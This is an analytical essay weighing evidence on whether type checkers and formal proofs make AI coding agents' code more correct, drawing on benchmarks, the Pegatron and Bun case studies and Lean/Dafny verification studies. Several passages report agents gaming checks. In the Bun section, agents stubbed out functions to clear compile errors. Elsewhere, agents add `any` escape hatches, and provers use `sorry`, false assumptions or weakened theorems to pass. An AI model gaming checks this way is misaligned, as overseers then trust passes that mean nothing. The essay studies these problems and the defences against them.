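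More runs on the same app would not show whether the result holds for other apps. Rails apps are also hard to type-check because Rails creates many methods while the program runs, such as one for each column in a database table, and a checker can't find their definitions in the code. Unless a tool generates type descriptions for these methods, part of the app remains unchecked.

### Whether both results can be true

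The Rails experiment found no clear gain, but it was too small to rule out the four-point gain found in Meta's code, a considerably larger gain, or a loss. It is therefore weak evidence against the Meta result. The comparison of ten languages adds little, since most of the agents there probably worked without the frequent, automatic checks that Meta's agents had.

There are also reasons to expect a real difference. Meta's developers had maintained the types in their code for years as part of their normal standards, while Evil Martians added types to a Rails app for a comparison. Meta's agents received errors automatically after each edit, while the agents working on the Rails app had instructions to run the tools themselves. The models may also be less proficient with RBS and Sorbet than with Python's annotations, which appear in far more public code. Endoh suspected the same of Steep, another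 Ruby checker.

The findings on time are harder to reconcile. Meta's agents finished 14% sooner with a checker, even though they used Pyre, which Into says was too slow for Meta's developers. In the Rails app, type tools took up from a fifth to slightly more than a quarter of the agents' time. Checking types may reduce the time an agent spends on other work, such as tests or searches, so the agents weren't necessarily slower overall, but the reduction would have to be large to offset the time spent on type tools.

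This may be partly because of who writes the types. In Endoh's experiment, agents had to write every annotation themselves, and mypy made them about 1.7 times slower. Meta's agents mostly got their type information from annotations that other people had written. On this view, types slow an agent down when it writes a new program but speed it up when it works on an existing one that is already well typed. A codebase with few types would give the agent little information and many irrelevant errors.

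An experiment could test this explanation by having the same model attempt the same issues in three versions of a well-typed Python project: one without annotations, one with annotations but no checker, and one with annotations and a check after every edit. Comparing the first two versions would show what the annotations add as context, and comparing the last two would show what the checker adds. Detecting a gain of four percentage points from a starting rate near 80% would take roughly 1,500 runs per version, or fewer if the results were compared task by task. Extra tests for calls that the original developers had to update would show whether agents with a checker miss fewer of those calls.

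## What deployed projects and practitioners report

A benchmark scores a change once, by running hidden tests. People keep using and repairing the code in a deployed project, so its history can reveal faults that a benchmark would miss. But teams rarely build the same project both with and without types, which makes the effect of types hard to isolate.

### Repairs before and after a change of model

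*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports the number of repairs in a production system with TypeScript user interfaces and Python server code at the Taiwanese company Pegatron. One developer used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for 28 days, then Opencode, an open-source coding agent, with GLM-5.1 and 5.2 for the next 28 days. The GLM models are open and ran in compressed form on the company's own hardware.

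Their measure, the fix commit ratio, is the share of commits whose message contains "fix", "bug", "issue", "patch" or "correct". They assigned each commit to a language by the files it changed:

| Language | Repairs with Opus | Share | Repairs with GLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 46 of 95 commits | 48.4% | 198 of 228 commits | 86.8% |
| TypeScript | 20 of 48 commits | 41.7% | 50 of 79 commits | 63.3% |

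The share of repairs rose by 38 percentage points in Python and 22 in TypeScript. Peng and colleagues suggest that TypeScript's checker exposed GLM's mistakes while the agent was still working, so the agent fixed them without a separate commit. They argue that similar mistakes in Python tended to surface only when the program or its tests ran.

But the project type-checked both languages, running mypy on the Python and TypeScript's compiler on the TypeScript before new code could reach the shared repository. The table therefore compares two checked languages, though mypy may have covered less of the code. The work also differed, since web pages and servers go wrong in different ways and at different rates.

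Peng and colleagues say the gap between the languages was not significant in either period taken alone. That is clearly right for Opus, where the gap was 7 points. For GLM it was 24 points, and an ordinary chi-squared test on the published counts gives a value of about 21, above the 3.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. But the test assumes that commits are independent, and these were not. At one point in the GLM period, the developer made 58 repair commits in a row.

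The kinds of repair say more about types than the languages do:

| Kind of repair | Opus | GLM |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and type errors | 2 | 20 |
| Misused libraries and interfaces | 3 | 29 |
| Logical errors | 61 | 196 |
| Tests and build system | 47 | 30 |

In one of the 20 cases, a server returned a dictionary for one kind of request and a list for another. GLM's code did not declare both types, so mypy rejected it. Another repair fixed an HTTP client that had picked up the system's proxy settings and was sending internal traffic through an external server, even though every value in that code had the right type. The count of 20 omits type errors that GLM fixed in the same session it made them, because those fixes left no separate commit. But among the mistakes that remained after the session, logical errors outnumbered syntax and type errors by about ten to one.

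Peng, the developer, knew the hypothesis. The model, its compression and the agent all changed at once, so the study cannot show which caused the extra repairs. In their comparison of GitHub projects, Ray and colleagues also mislabelled many commits because they sorted them by keyword.

### Escape hatches in real pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which the maintainers can merge or reject. In *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026) searched AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents and humans. They found 545 TypeScript changes involving types by agents and 269 by humans.

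The agents' pull requests added an average of 2.16 uses of `any` each, nine times the human average of 0.24. The published effect size of 0.32 implies a standard deviation of about 6, so much of the difference must come from a minority of pull requests that each added many uses of `any`.

Agents also used more of TypeScript's type features than humans did, both to write types and to make exceptions to them. Their pull requests contained an average of 5.5 to 6.7 different advanced features, depending on the agent, compared with 2.7 for humans. Some of these features were further escape hatches, such as the exclamation mark, which makes the checker treat a value as present, and the `as` keyword, which makes it treat a value as a particular type.

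Longer pull requests would contain more of everything, but length is probably not the main reason. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found relatively small differences between agents and humans in the number of lines added or changed. But that comparison covers AIDev pull requests in general, and those about types could differ.

Lee and colleagues were surprised that maintainers merged a larger share of the agents' pull requests. The last two rows here are calculated from their figures:

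| Outcome | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 45.8% | 25.3% |
| Rejected | 42.6% | 2.6% |
| Neither | 11.6% | 72.1% |
| Merged, of those decided | 52% | 91% |

Most of the human pull requests were still open. Among pull requests with a decision, maintainers accepted 91% of those from humans and about half of those from agents, which reverses the comparison. The true human rate may be lower, since maintainers may leave a pull request open when they don't want it.

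Merge rates also depend on what a change is for. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 7,156 pull requests from the same dataset, maintainers accepted 82.1% of changes to documentation and 66.1% of new features. In Lee and colleagues' sample, GitHub Copilot had the lowest merge rate of the five agents (33.0%), though it was the only one that removed more uses of `any` than it added. OpenAI Codex had the highest (60.3%), though it added 2.34 uses of `any` for each one it removed. Differences in the kinds of changes they submitted may explain this, but there is no sign that maintainers rejected agents' pull requests for using `any`.

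Lee and colleagues conclude that agents prioritize getting code to compile over keeping its types sound. Their counts fit that explanation but don't establish it, because an agent may also write `any` when a library has no types. They also didn't check whether the pull requests with more `any` caused more bugs. Bogner and Merkel found no such link in projects written by people. The data dates from October 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may behave differently. But if they still use `any` this freely, parts of a TypeScript project can lose type checking without the compiler reporting an error.

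### A large change to a TypeScript program

Some projects let agents make changes too large for anyone to review. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes one such change to a 717,725-line TypeScript program. The program is a coding agent that runs as an extension for the editor VS Code. Abenhaïm wrote it, his company distributes it, and he used it with GPT-5.6 Sol to change its own code.

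The program assumed that a panel in the editor would stay open while a model's answer was arriving. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close and reopen the panel without interrupting the answer or causing text to be lost or repeated. TypeScript's types can require each piece of the answer to be text, but they do not ordinarily specify that each piece must appear exactly once, or what should happen if the user closes the panel before the answer finishes.

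The agent first wrote a specification and checked it against the existing code in 14 rounds. It then wrote the new code in 2 hours and 22 minutes. By design, it does not correct compile errors or failed tests as it writes. A separate session fixed the remaining syntax, typing and unit-test errors in less than an hour.

After that, the agent compared the code with the specification 17 times, each time in a new session, and made 116 corrections. Each comparison took 7 to 45 minutes, and the corrections took another 15 to 60 minutes per round, so this stage lasted about 6 to 28 hours. Even the fifteenth round led to ten corrections. Abenhaïm ran the program for the first time after the last two rounds found nothing. He saw no bugs then or in about 30 later sessions, and the existing unit tests showed no regressions.

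The 116 corrections show how much can be wrong with a program after its type errors are gone, although they include departures from the specification that a user might never have noticed, so they are not a count of bugs. Abenhaïm does not say how many type errors there were. The time needed to fix them is a poor measure of how much the checker helped, because the change touched 189 files and a checker that lists every broken connection between them may have saved the agent a long search. To find out, someone would have to make the same change in plain JavaScript.

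### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun, like Node.js, runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside the browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated it from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner, who created Bun, works for Anthropic, which owns it, and used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model. Zig and Rust are both statically typed, so the case is about moving to stronger guarantees rather than adding static types.

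Zig programmers have to write memory cleanup everywhere it is needed, and it is easy to miss a place. Many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after releasing it, releasing it twice or never releasing it. Rust's ownership rules turn the first two mistakes into compile errors in safe code, and Rust runs the cleanup automatically when a value goes out of scope. Sumner had considered a style guide for managing memory in Zig, but thought compiler errors gave better feedback.

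As many as 64 agents at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig, staying as close to the original as they could. Different faults came to light at different stages:

| Stage | What it found |
|---|---|
| Compiler | About 16,000 errors |
| Reviewing agents | Bugs in code that compiled, including misuse of memory |
| First runs | A crash as soon as Bun started |
| Test suite on the build servers | 972 test files with failures at first, 23 two days later |
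| Use after the merge | 19 known regressions, all since fixed |

The 16,000 compiler errors gave the agents a convenient work list, which they saved to a file, grouped by component and divided up. But the number does not show how many bugs Rust prevented, because many of the fixes supplied functions that the agents had not yet translated. A compiler for any language would have reported those missing functions.

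Told to make everything compile, some agents at first took the instruction literally and removed errors by replacing the functions that contained them with empty stand-ins. Others wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and this stopped within a few hours.

Rust's compiler cannot check what a C library does with a pointer, so some memory bugs still compile. In one case, Rust code called libuv, a library written in C, to close a connection to another program. Libuv does this a moment later and needs the connection's memory until then, but Rust's automatic cleanup released the memory as soon as the variable went out of scope. Libuv would then have used the released memory and released it again, which are errors that automatic cleanup often prevents. A reviewing agent that had been given only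 the changed code found the bug.

About 4% of Bun's Rust code is inside `unsafe` blocks, mostly single lines that deal with C or C++. Sumner expects the share to fall, but not to zero, because Bun will keep using C and C++ libraries.

Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, Bun's developers had put a necessary update inside an `assert`, a check that a condition holds. Zig always runs the code inside it. The agents replaced it with Rust's `debug_assert!`, which disappears from the released version along with the update, so some pages stopped refreshing properly when a developer edited them. In another case, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048. Both numbers have the same type, so type checking could not catch the mistake. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to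 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

The placeholder also exposed an old bug in the Zig code that could write just past the end of a list. Rust caught the bad write with a run-time check, not a type rule, and stopped the program before it could overwrite other memory. Zig has the same check, but Bun's developers had turned it off on macOS and Linux for speed.

The Rust version fixed 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig version. Building the same project 2,000 times in one process used 609 megabytes of memory, down from 6,745. Rust doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the team also improved its tool for detecting leaks. The clearest sign in Sumner's account that the language itself made a difference is that the team had tried to fix this leak in Zig but never merged the attempt, partly because they could not be confident in it without automatic cleanup.

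Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 2026, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, inspected his copy of Claude Code in July and confirmed that it contained the new version. Such wide use would probably have exposed any common and serious fault, but it doesn't show how much the compiler contributed compared with the reviewing agents or a test suite with more than a million checks.

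### The arguments practitioners make

The best argument for types from a practitioner is that tests miss some errors. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, Matsakis (2026), one of Rust's lead designers, describes agents whose code passes his first few tests and then fails the next one in a way he could not have imagined. A type checker also covers code that no test runs, and Rust's rules go beyond matching names and kinds of values. For example, ownership triggers cleanup that automatically closes a program's network connections.

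But when Matsakis investigates these strange failures, he finds that the agent misunderstood the logic he wanted. A type checker would catch that only if the types expressed the logic, and he accepts that type systems cannot show that a program is correct. He quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who called Rust perfect for agents because code that compiles is more or less correct, and sees some truth in this. Bun's Rust version is a counterexample, since it compiled but crashed on startup. However, it was closely translated from Zig, so it makes less use of Rust's types than a program designed for Rust would.

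Agents may not fully use those types in new code either. According to the abstract of Matsakis's talk *RIIIR* (2026), agents fail to make the best use of Rust's idioms. His remedy is a tool that gives an agent instructions suited to the libraries a project uses.

GitHub also argues that types help teams, because they act as a contract that all the code in a project has to meet, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. The contract becomes more useful as people accept more code they didn't write. This argument would hold even if agents didn't write better code in typed languages. It is hard to test with a benchmark in which one agent works alone, and the 94% figure that GitHub quotes has little bearing on it.

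Other practitioners put less weight on types. Ronacher says that agents do much better in languages they have seen a lot of, but that the quality of a language's tools and how fast it changes matter too. He says Zig seems to be rare in training data and is changing quickly, but an agent can manage with the right documentation. Swift is well represented, but agents struggle with the tools for building Mac and iPhone apps. Both languages are statically typed, so static typing does not explain the difference. José Valim's case for Elixir also rests partly on its documentation and stability.

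These views conflict less than they seem to, because a type checker is one of the tools. Ronacher's argument also favours a type checker that is fast and gives clear messages, but it would count against a typed language whose checker is slow or reports hundreds of errors unrelated to the task.

### Why adoption figures do not settle the question

TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub in August 2025, ahead of Python and JavaScript. According to GitHub, about 2.6 million developers were using it, 66% more than a year earlier. Rust is growing quickly too. Matsakis quotes David Tolnay as saying that Meta's engineers had written twice as much Rust so far in 2026 as in the previous nine years combined.

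Such figures measure which languages people choose, and people can choose a language for reasons unrelated to correctness. GitHub attributes part of TypeScript's growth to frameworks such as Next.js and Angular, which set up new projects in TypeScript by default, and describes the evidence for AI's role as only correlative. Matsakis gives two other reasons for Rust's popularity: agents make it easy to try a new language, and Rust programs run fast. If an agent can write any language with equal ease, a developer may as well pick one that produces a faster program.

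The amount of code is an especially poor guide when agents write it. A company whose agents produce ten times as much code will have more Rust even if its developers like Rust no more than before, and the total includes code that later needs repair. GitHub's other examples of fast-growing typed languages are Luau, used to write Roblox games, and Typst, used to typeset documents. Their growth may have more to do with Roblox and dissatisfaction with LaTeX than with type checking.

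Some developers choose typed languages because they expect agents to make fewer mistakes in them. Treating that choice as evidence that they are right would be circular. A typed language's popularity could also reduce mistakes without any help from the type checker, since more public TypeScript, for example, gives later models more of it to learn from.

Companies that use agents heavily could provide better evidence from records they already have, by comparing how often teams revert or repair merged changes in typed and untyped parts of the same codebase, for similar work by the same agents. Peng and colleagues' repair counts are some evidence of this kind, but they come from one developer, and both languages had a type checker.

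## Dependent types and machine-checked specifications

A few languages have types that can state everything a function should do. In those languages, a sorting function that returns the wrong list causes a type error.

### A sorting function in Lean

Lean is both a programming language and a tool for checking proofs. An ordinary Lean type for a sorting function says only that a list of integers goes in and another comes out:

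```lean
def sort (xs : List Int) : List Int := xs
```

This function returns its input unchanged, and Lean accepts it. A dependent type can demand more because it can mention values. The next type requires the function to return a list `ys` together with a proof that each element is no larger than any that comes after it:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Int) :
    { ys : List Int // ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) } :=
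  ⟨[], List.Pairwise.nil⟩
```

Lean accepts this function too, although it returns an empty list for every input. An empty list has no elements out of order, and `List.Pairwise.nil` is the proof of that. The type also has to demand the same elements:

```lean
def sort (xs : List Int) :
    { ys : List Int // ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ ys.Perm xs } := ...
```

`∧` means "and", and `ys.Perm xs` means that `ys` contains the same elements as `xs`, each the same number of times, in any order. A function that always returns the empty list no longer fits the type, because it would need a proof that the empty list is a rearrangement of every input, including [1]. Only one list meets both conditions for a given input, so the type fully determines the output. The type does not limit the running time, so a function that tries every order until it finds the sorted one also fits.

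Whoever replaces the dots has to write a proof as well as a program. Insertion sort, for example, takes the elements one at a time and puts each into its place in an already sorted list. The proof has to show that each insertion keeps the list sorted and adds the new element without losing any others. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, then checks every step.

Idris and Agda have dependent types too. In Idris, a program can compute a type, pass it to a function or store it in a variable like any other value, as *Idris 2* (2021) explains.

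### Specifications for an automatic prover

Dafny and Verus (an extension of Rust) keep ordinary types and put the specification next to them. In Dafny, the demands on a sorting function look like this:

```dafny
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
```

Dafny turns the program and its specification into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, which searches for a proof automatically. The programmer supplies hints where the solver can't find one. A common hint is a loop invariant, a fact that holds before and after each pass through a loop. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, counts such hints as "ghost" code because they guide the prover without affecting the running program. In Lean, a person or a model writes the proof, usually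 as a series of commands called tactics.

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes the trade-off between solvers and Lean. Solvers accept only questions written in a simple logical language, which makes them predictable enough for Amazon to run one a billion times a day in the security controls of its S3 storage service. Lean's logic is far more general, but its proofs are harder to automate. A solver that fails may not give much information about why, whereas Lean shows what remains to be proved after each step, so a model can see where an attempt went wrong.

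### GPT-5 on Idris exercises

A model has to write code that compiles before it can prove anything in a language with dependent types. Idris, one such language, is a hard case because little Idris code is public. GitHub has about 2,300 Idris repositories, compared with 24 million for Python. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* tested GPT-5 on 56 Idris exercises from Exercism, a website for practising programming. GPT-5 solved 22 on its first attempt. On the exercises Idris shares with other languages, it solved 45 of 50 in Python and 35 of 47 in Erlang.

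The researchers then tried several kinds of help on the exercises that GPT-5 had failed:

| Help | Exercises solved, of 56 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Failed tests from the website, one round | 27 |
| Failed tests from the website, five rounds | 27 |
| A guide to common errors, written by GPT-5 | 30 |
| The Idris reference manual | 34 |
| Compiler errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 |

Giving GPT-5 both compiler errors and failed tests raised its score from 39% to 96%. This comparison favours the compiler, because GPT-5 had up to 20 rounds with the compiler and at most five with the website's tests. But five rounds of test results helped no more than one, so extra rounds alone probably don't explain the gain. On the harder exercises, GPT-5 spent most of its attempts fixing compile errors and needed few more once the program compiled.

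The study provides little evidence about dependent types themselves. One exercise is to write a function that applies an operation to each element of a list, and the function's type is an ordinary generic one that Haskell could express. Solutions counted as correct if they passed tests. In the researchers' worked example, GPT-5's first draft had syntax errors, missing imports and undefined functions, which are typical mistakes in any unfamiliar language. The result shows that a compiler can help a strong model cope with such a language, but it doesn't show that a stronger type system made the model's programs more correct.

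### Writing the code, the specification and the proof

Verified programming consists of three tasks, and models are better at some than others. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) scores each task separately on 189 small problems in Lean. One problem is to remove the element at position *k* from a list. Its specification requires *k* to be a valid position and the result to be one element shorter than the original list, with the elements before *k* unchanged and those after *k* moved one place to the left. As in most Lean benchmarks, the function has an ordinary type, and a separate theorem states that it meets the specification.

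Checking a model's specification means comparing it with a reference. Let *P*(*x*) be the reference condition on the input *x*, *Q*(*x*, *y*) the reference demand on the output *y*, and *Q′*(*x*, *y*) the model's version of that demand. Then *Q′* is:

- *sound* if *P*(*x*) and *Q′*(*x*, *y*) together imply *Q*(*x*, *y*), so that it lets no wrong output through
- *complete* if *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*, *y*) together imply *Q′*(*x*, *y*), so that it rejects no correct output

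The sorting type that requires only the right order is complete but not sound, because it accepts the empty list as the result for any input. A type that required the same elements in strictly increasing order would be sound but not complete, because it would reject the correct result for [2, 2]. Ye and colleagues' software first tries to prove each implication and uses tests if it can't.

OpenAI's o3, the best model in 2025, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the problems, a sound and complete specification for 52.3%, and a valid proof for 4.9%. Giving models the reference specification helped them write the code, much as type definitions helped GPT-4 fill gaps in web applications. Giving them the reference code did not help them write the specification, and sometimes made their specifications worse.

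*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combined the three tasks. For each of 161 problems adapted from HumanEval, a model reads an English description, writes a specification and proves that it is equivalent to a hidden reference specification. The model then writes a program and proves that it meets the reference specification. No system in the original evaluation completed more than one problem.

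*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison across languages. It contains 12,504 specifications, supplied by people or existing benchmarks, for which the model writes the code and the proof. Models had five attempts on most tasks, with error messages between attempts. Together, the nine models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%. The mix of problems differed between languages, but the gap was just as wide on the problems from VERINA, where the nine models together solved 87% in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean.

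These figures do not show that Dafny's specifications are better than Lean's. Bursuc and colleagues point out that Verus programs must handle machine integers that can overflow, unlike Dafny's mathematical integers, and that models had trained on Lean mainly for mathematics. The models also saw the state of the Lean proof only between attempts, while a person writing Lean sees it continuously. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean tasks from the same benchmark when it could check its work and search Lean's mathematical library, with up to 50 calls to the model per task.

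### How quickly the proofs became easy

By the end of 2025, proof was no longer the obstacle on VERINA. In *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, Shanker (2025) announced that a prover from his company, Harmonic, had settled 183 of the 189 theorems. In October 2026, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues settled all 189 with Claude Fable 5, without training it further (*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, 2026). Their system lets an agent hand parts of a proof to other agents, which return only the finished result, so their failed attempts stay out of the first agent's context. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents.

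Proofs about Rust programs became cheap too. VeriContest, published in May 2026, contains contest problems with Rust solutions and Verus specifications. In its evaluation, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of the problems, a correct specification for 48% and a valid proof for 14%. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues then translated the programs and specifications into Lean with a tool made by their company, Asymptotic (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems. A typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. GPT-6.1 Sol proved a sample of ten theorems for about 40 cents each.

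| Benchmark | What the model writes | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Proof | 4.9% (o3) | 100% proved or refuted (Claude Fable 5) |
| CLEVER | Specification, code and proof | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Vericoding, Lean tasks | Code and proof | 18% (GPT-5) | 95% of a subset (GPT-5.4) |
| VeriContest | Proof | 14% (GPT-5.5, in Verus) | 100% (Claude Opus 5.5, in Lean) |

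Most of these programs are single functions, and larger ones remain difficult. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on writing and proving whole repositories with several modules. The best agent met more than 80% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of 43 repositories. Agents struggled to find invariants that hold across a whole program and to keep its parts consistent. The benchmark lacks concurrent programs, which people also find hard to verify.

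Ganguly and colleagues made a harder test by translating Rust contest solutions into Lean and having an agent write new statements about them. With 30 minutes per statement, their system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. This is well below the perfect score on VeriContest, which also uses translated Rust, but every VeriContest problem came with a human-reviewed specification and an existing proof. Some of the agent's statements may be false, though the system refuted none of the sampled ones within the time limit.

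The way a program is written also affects how hard it is to prove correct. *P³* (2026) had an agent plan the program and its proof together instead of writing the program first. With Gemini 3 Pro, this raised the share of VERINA problems with an accepted program and proof from 60.8% to 72.0%.

### Why mathematics has an easier target

Agents have written much longer proofs in mathematics. Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days in 2026 to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

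Nobody has to read 13 million lines to trust that the theorem is true. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in Lean like this:

```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : Nat) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The statement uses only whole numbers, addition, powers and comparison, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. In Anthropic's project, people wrote only this one-line statement, and Claude wrote everything else, including about 30,000 intermediate theorems. A badly chosen intermediate theorem could waste the agents' time but could not make the final result false, because Lean checks every step from the basic rules to the goal. Other theorems are harder to state correctly. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, lists 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, so a reader would also have to check that each definition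 describes the right groups.

Most software has no such statement. For `discounted`, an obvious specification is that the result equals *price* − *price* × *percent* / 100, and it would rule out the faulty formula. But someone at the shop still has to decide how to round to whole cents, what to do with a discount above 100%, and whether two discounts can apply to the same item. A proof can show that the code follows those decisions, but not that the decisions are what the shop wants. Even a carefully written standard can be ambiguous. Luu found that the official zstd program failed a test based on an ambiguous passage in its own specification.

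When the task is to translate an existing program, that program can supply the missing specification. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, software derives a specification from code in Rocq, another proof language, and a model must translate the code into Lean and prove that the translation meets the specification. The company used this method to translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook. But a specification derived this way includes any faults in the old program. If Bun's agents had been required to prove that the Rust version behaved exactly like the Zig version, they would have had to preserve the 128 bugs that the move fixed.

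### How often the specification is wrong

A valid proof guarantees that code meets its specification, even in branches that no test runs. Some programmers therefore expect full specifications to solve the problem of incorrect code from models. Under the shift hypothesis, the remaining failures would come from the specification, and several studies have measured how often specifications are wrong.

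Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had agents audit CLEVER's 161 hand-written specifications. The agents found errors in 80 of them, and CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding. In 48 cases, the writer had expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean. In others, the writer had misread the English description.

The most common Lean mistake, found in 15 problems, was writing "and" instead of "if … then". Suppose a specification for `discounted` should require that *if* the percentage is at most 100, the result is not negative. With "and", it requires that the percentage is at most 100 *and* the result is not negative. No program can satisfy this, because the function does not control what percentage a caller passes in.

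Trying to prove a program correct will expose a specification that is impossible to meet, but a specification that is too weak makes the proof easier. Claude Opus 4.6 proved 104 programs correct against CLEVER's reference specifications, but 34 of those specifications were wrong. For GPT-5.4, 33 of 105 were wrong. Some of the programs proved against wrong specifications may still do what the English description asks, but the proofs do not establish that. The agents did better with their own specifications than with the reference ones. Claude wrote a specification that it judged valid, and a program proved to meet it, for 151 of the 157 problems that remained after excluding four that other defects in the benchmark made impossible. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable.

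VERINA has errors too, although at least two of its developers reviewed every problem and each reference program and specification passed its tests. *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that 23 of the 183 theorems Harmonic's prover settled were false. The reference program did not meet the reference specification in those cases, so at least one of them was wrong. Ganguly and colleagues count refutations as successes in their later perfect score, so unless someone had corrected those 23 problems, their system proved at most 166 programs correct.

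Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solutions that had passed every check and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. For VeriContest, by contrast, Serbanuta and colleagues found no wrong specifications among those they checked after translation. Test suites covered 658 of the 1,007 specifications, and an agent reviewed most of the others, but from 178 of these it checked only a sample of 40.

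A model that writes the specification after seeing the code may describe the code instead of the requirements. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models faulty programs along with the requirements and asked for specifications. Most of the specifications did not let the faulty program pass. Among those that did, more than half reproduced the program's error rather than just being too weak, and for GPT-5.5 the share was 82%. For the faulty discount function, such a specification would define the result as *price* − *percent* / 100. It would be trivial to prove that the function meets this specification, but the function would still charge the customer 79.75 instead of 60.

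### What the proof takes for granted

A proof also depends on the software that checks it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a very short, bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Lean (2026) encourages people to write independent versions of the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, because disagreements between them expose bugs.

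Agents can also get past a checker without exploiting a bug, by leaving a `sorry` in place of a proof, adding a convenient assumption or weakening the theorem. Ganguly and colleagues therefore fix the statement before the prover starts, allow only a short list of basic assumptions and recheck the finished file separately. Bursuc and colleagues screened for similar tricks in Dafny and Verus, such as `assume(false)`, a false assumption from which anything can be proved.

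Finally, the program that runs may not be the one in the proof. Ganguly and colleagues prove facts about a Lean translation of each Rust program. Their evidence that the two behave alike comes from ordinary testing, in which they run both on the same inputs. Serbanuta and colleagues compared 19,555 test cases for 105 programs and found no difference, but for 27 problems they first had to rewrite part of the code or specification in a form their tools could handle. Proofs also usually leave out libraries written in other languages. The bug in Bun's Rust code that released memory too early depended on what a C library would do later, and a proof about the Rust code would have caught it only if someone had correctly stated the library's behaviour.

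### Is a specification easier to review than the code?

Supporters of formal verification reply that a person has to review only the specification, which is shorter than the code. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is indeed far shorter than its proof. The difference is much smaller in VERINA, where the median is 4 lines of specification for 9 lines of code, and the longest specification has 62 lines while the longest program has 38. VeriContest's specification for reversing the digits of an integer defines the reversal step by step and is about as long as the program.

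A short specification can also be hard to read correctly. The empty-list function passes because a clause is missing, and many of CLEVER's errors are a single wrong symbol. People who knew Lean wrote those specifications for others to rely on, and half were wrong. But a specification can reduce reviewing work when the code changes often. If an agent rewrites a sorting function ten times for speed, the reviewer does not have to read any of the new versions as long as the requirements stay the same.

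Tools can do part of the work of reviewing specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues tested specifications on examples, requiring them to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Pairing the input [2, 1] with an empty output would have been enough to expose the weak sorting type. Sosso and colleagues had an agent write its own specification from the English description and try to prove it equivalent to the reference specification. This exposed most of CLEVER's errors, while trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half.

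A disagreement between two specifications can also mean that the request was unclear. In 13 of CLEVER's problems, the reference was sound but the English description allowed another reasonable reading, and no specification from Claude matched the reference. A 2026 post on ploeh blog argues that a language designed for AI should have a powerful type checker, perhaps with dependent types, even if people would find it inconvenient. The post concedes that no such language prevents bugs caused by misunderstanding what the customer wanted.

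## What a passed type check tells an overseer

A coding agent can produce more code than anyone has time to read, so the overseer, whoever is responsible for that code, has to rely partly on indirect signs that it works. A passed type check is one of the easiest to get. Its value depends on how many incorrect programs the checker would have rejected and on how the agent got rid of any type errors.

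### How much a pass is worth

Let *p* be the share of programs that are correct before the check, and *d* the share of wrong programs that the checker rejects. Suppose for now that it rejects no correct programs. The programs that pass are then all the correct ones, *p*, and the wrong ones that the checker misses, (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The chance that a program is correct, given that it passed, is:

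P(correct | pass) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

If 800 of 1,000 programs are correct and *d* is 0.15, the checker rejects 30 of the 200 wrong programs and misses 170. Of the 970 programs that pass, 800 are correct, or 82%. The same calculation for other values gives:

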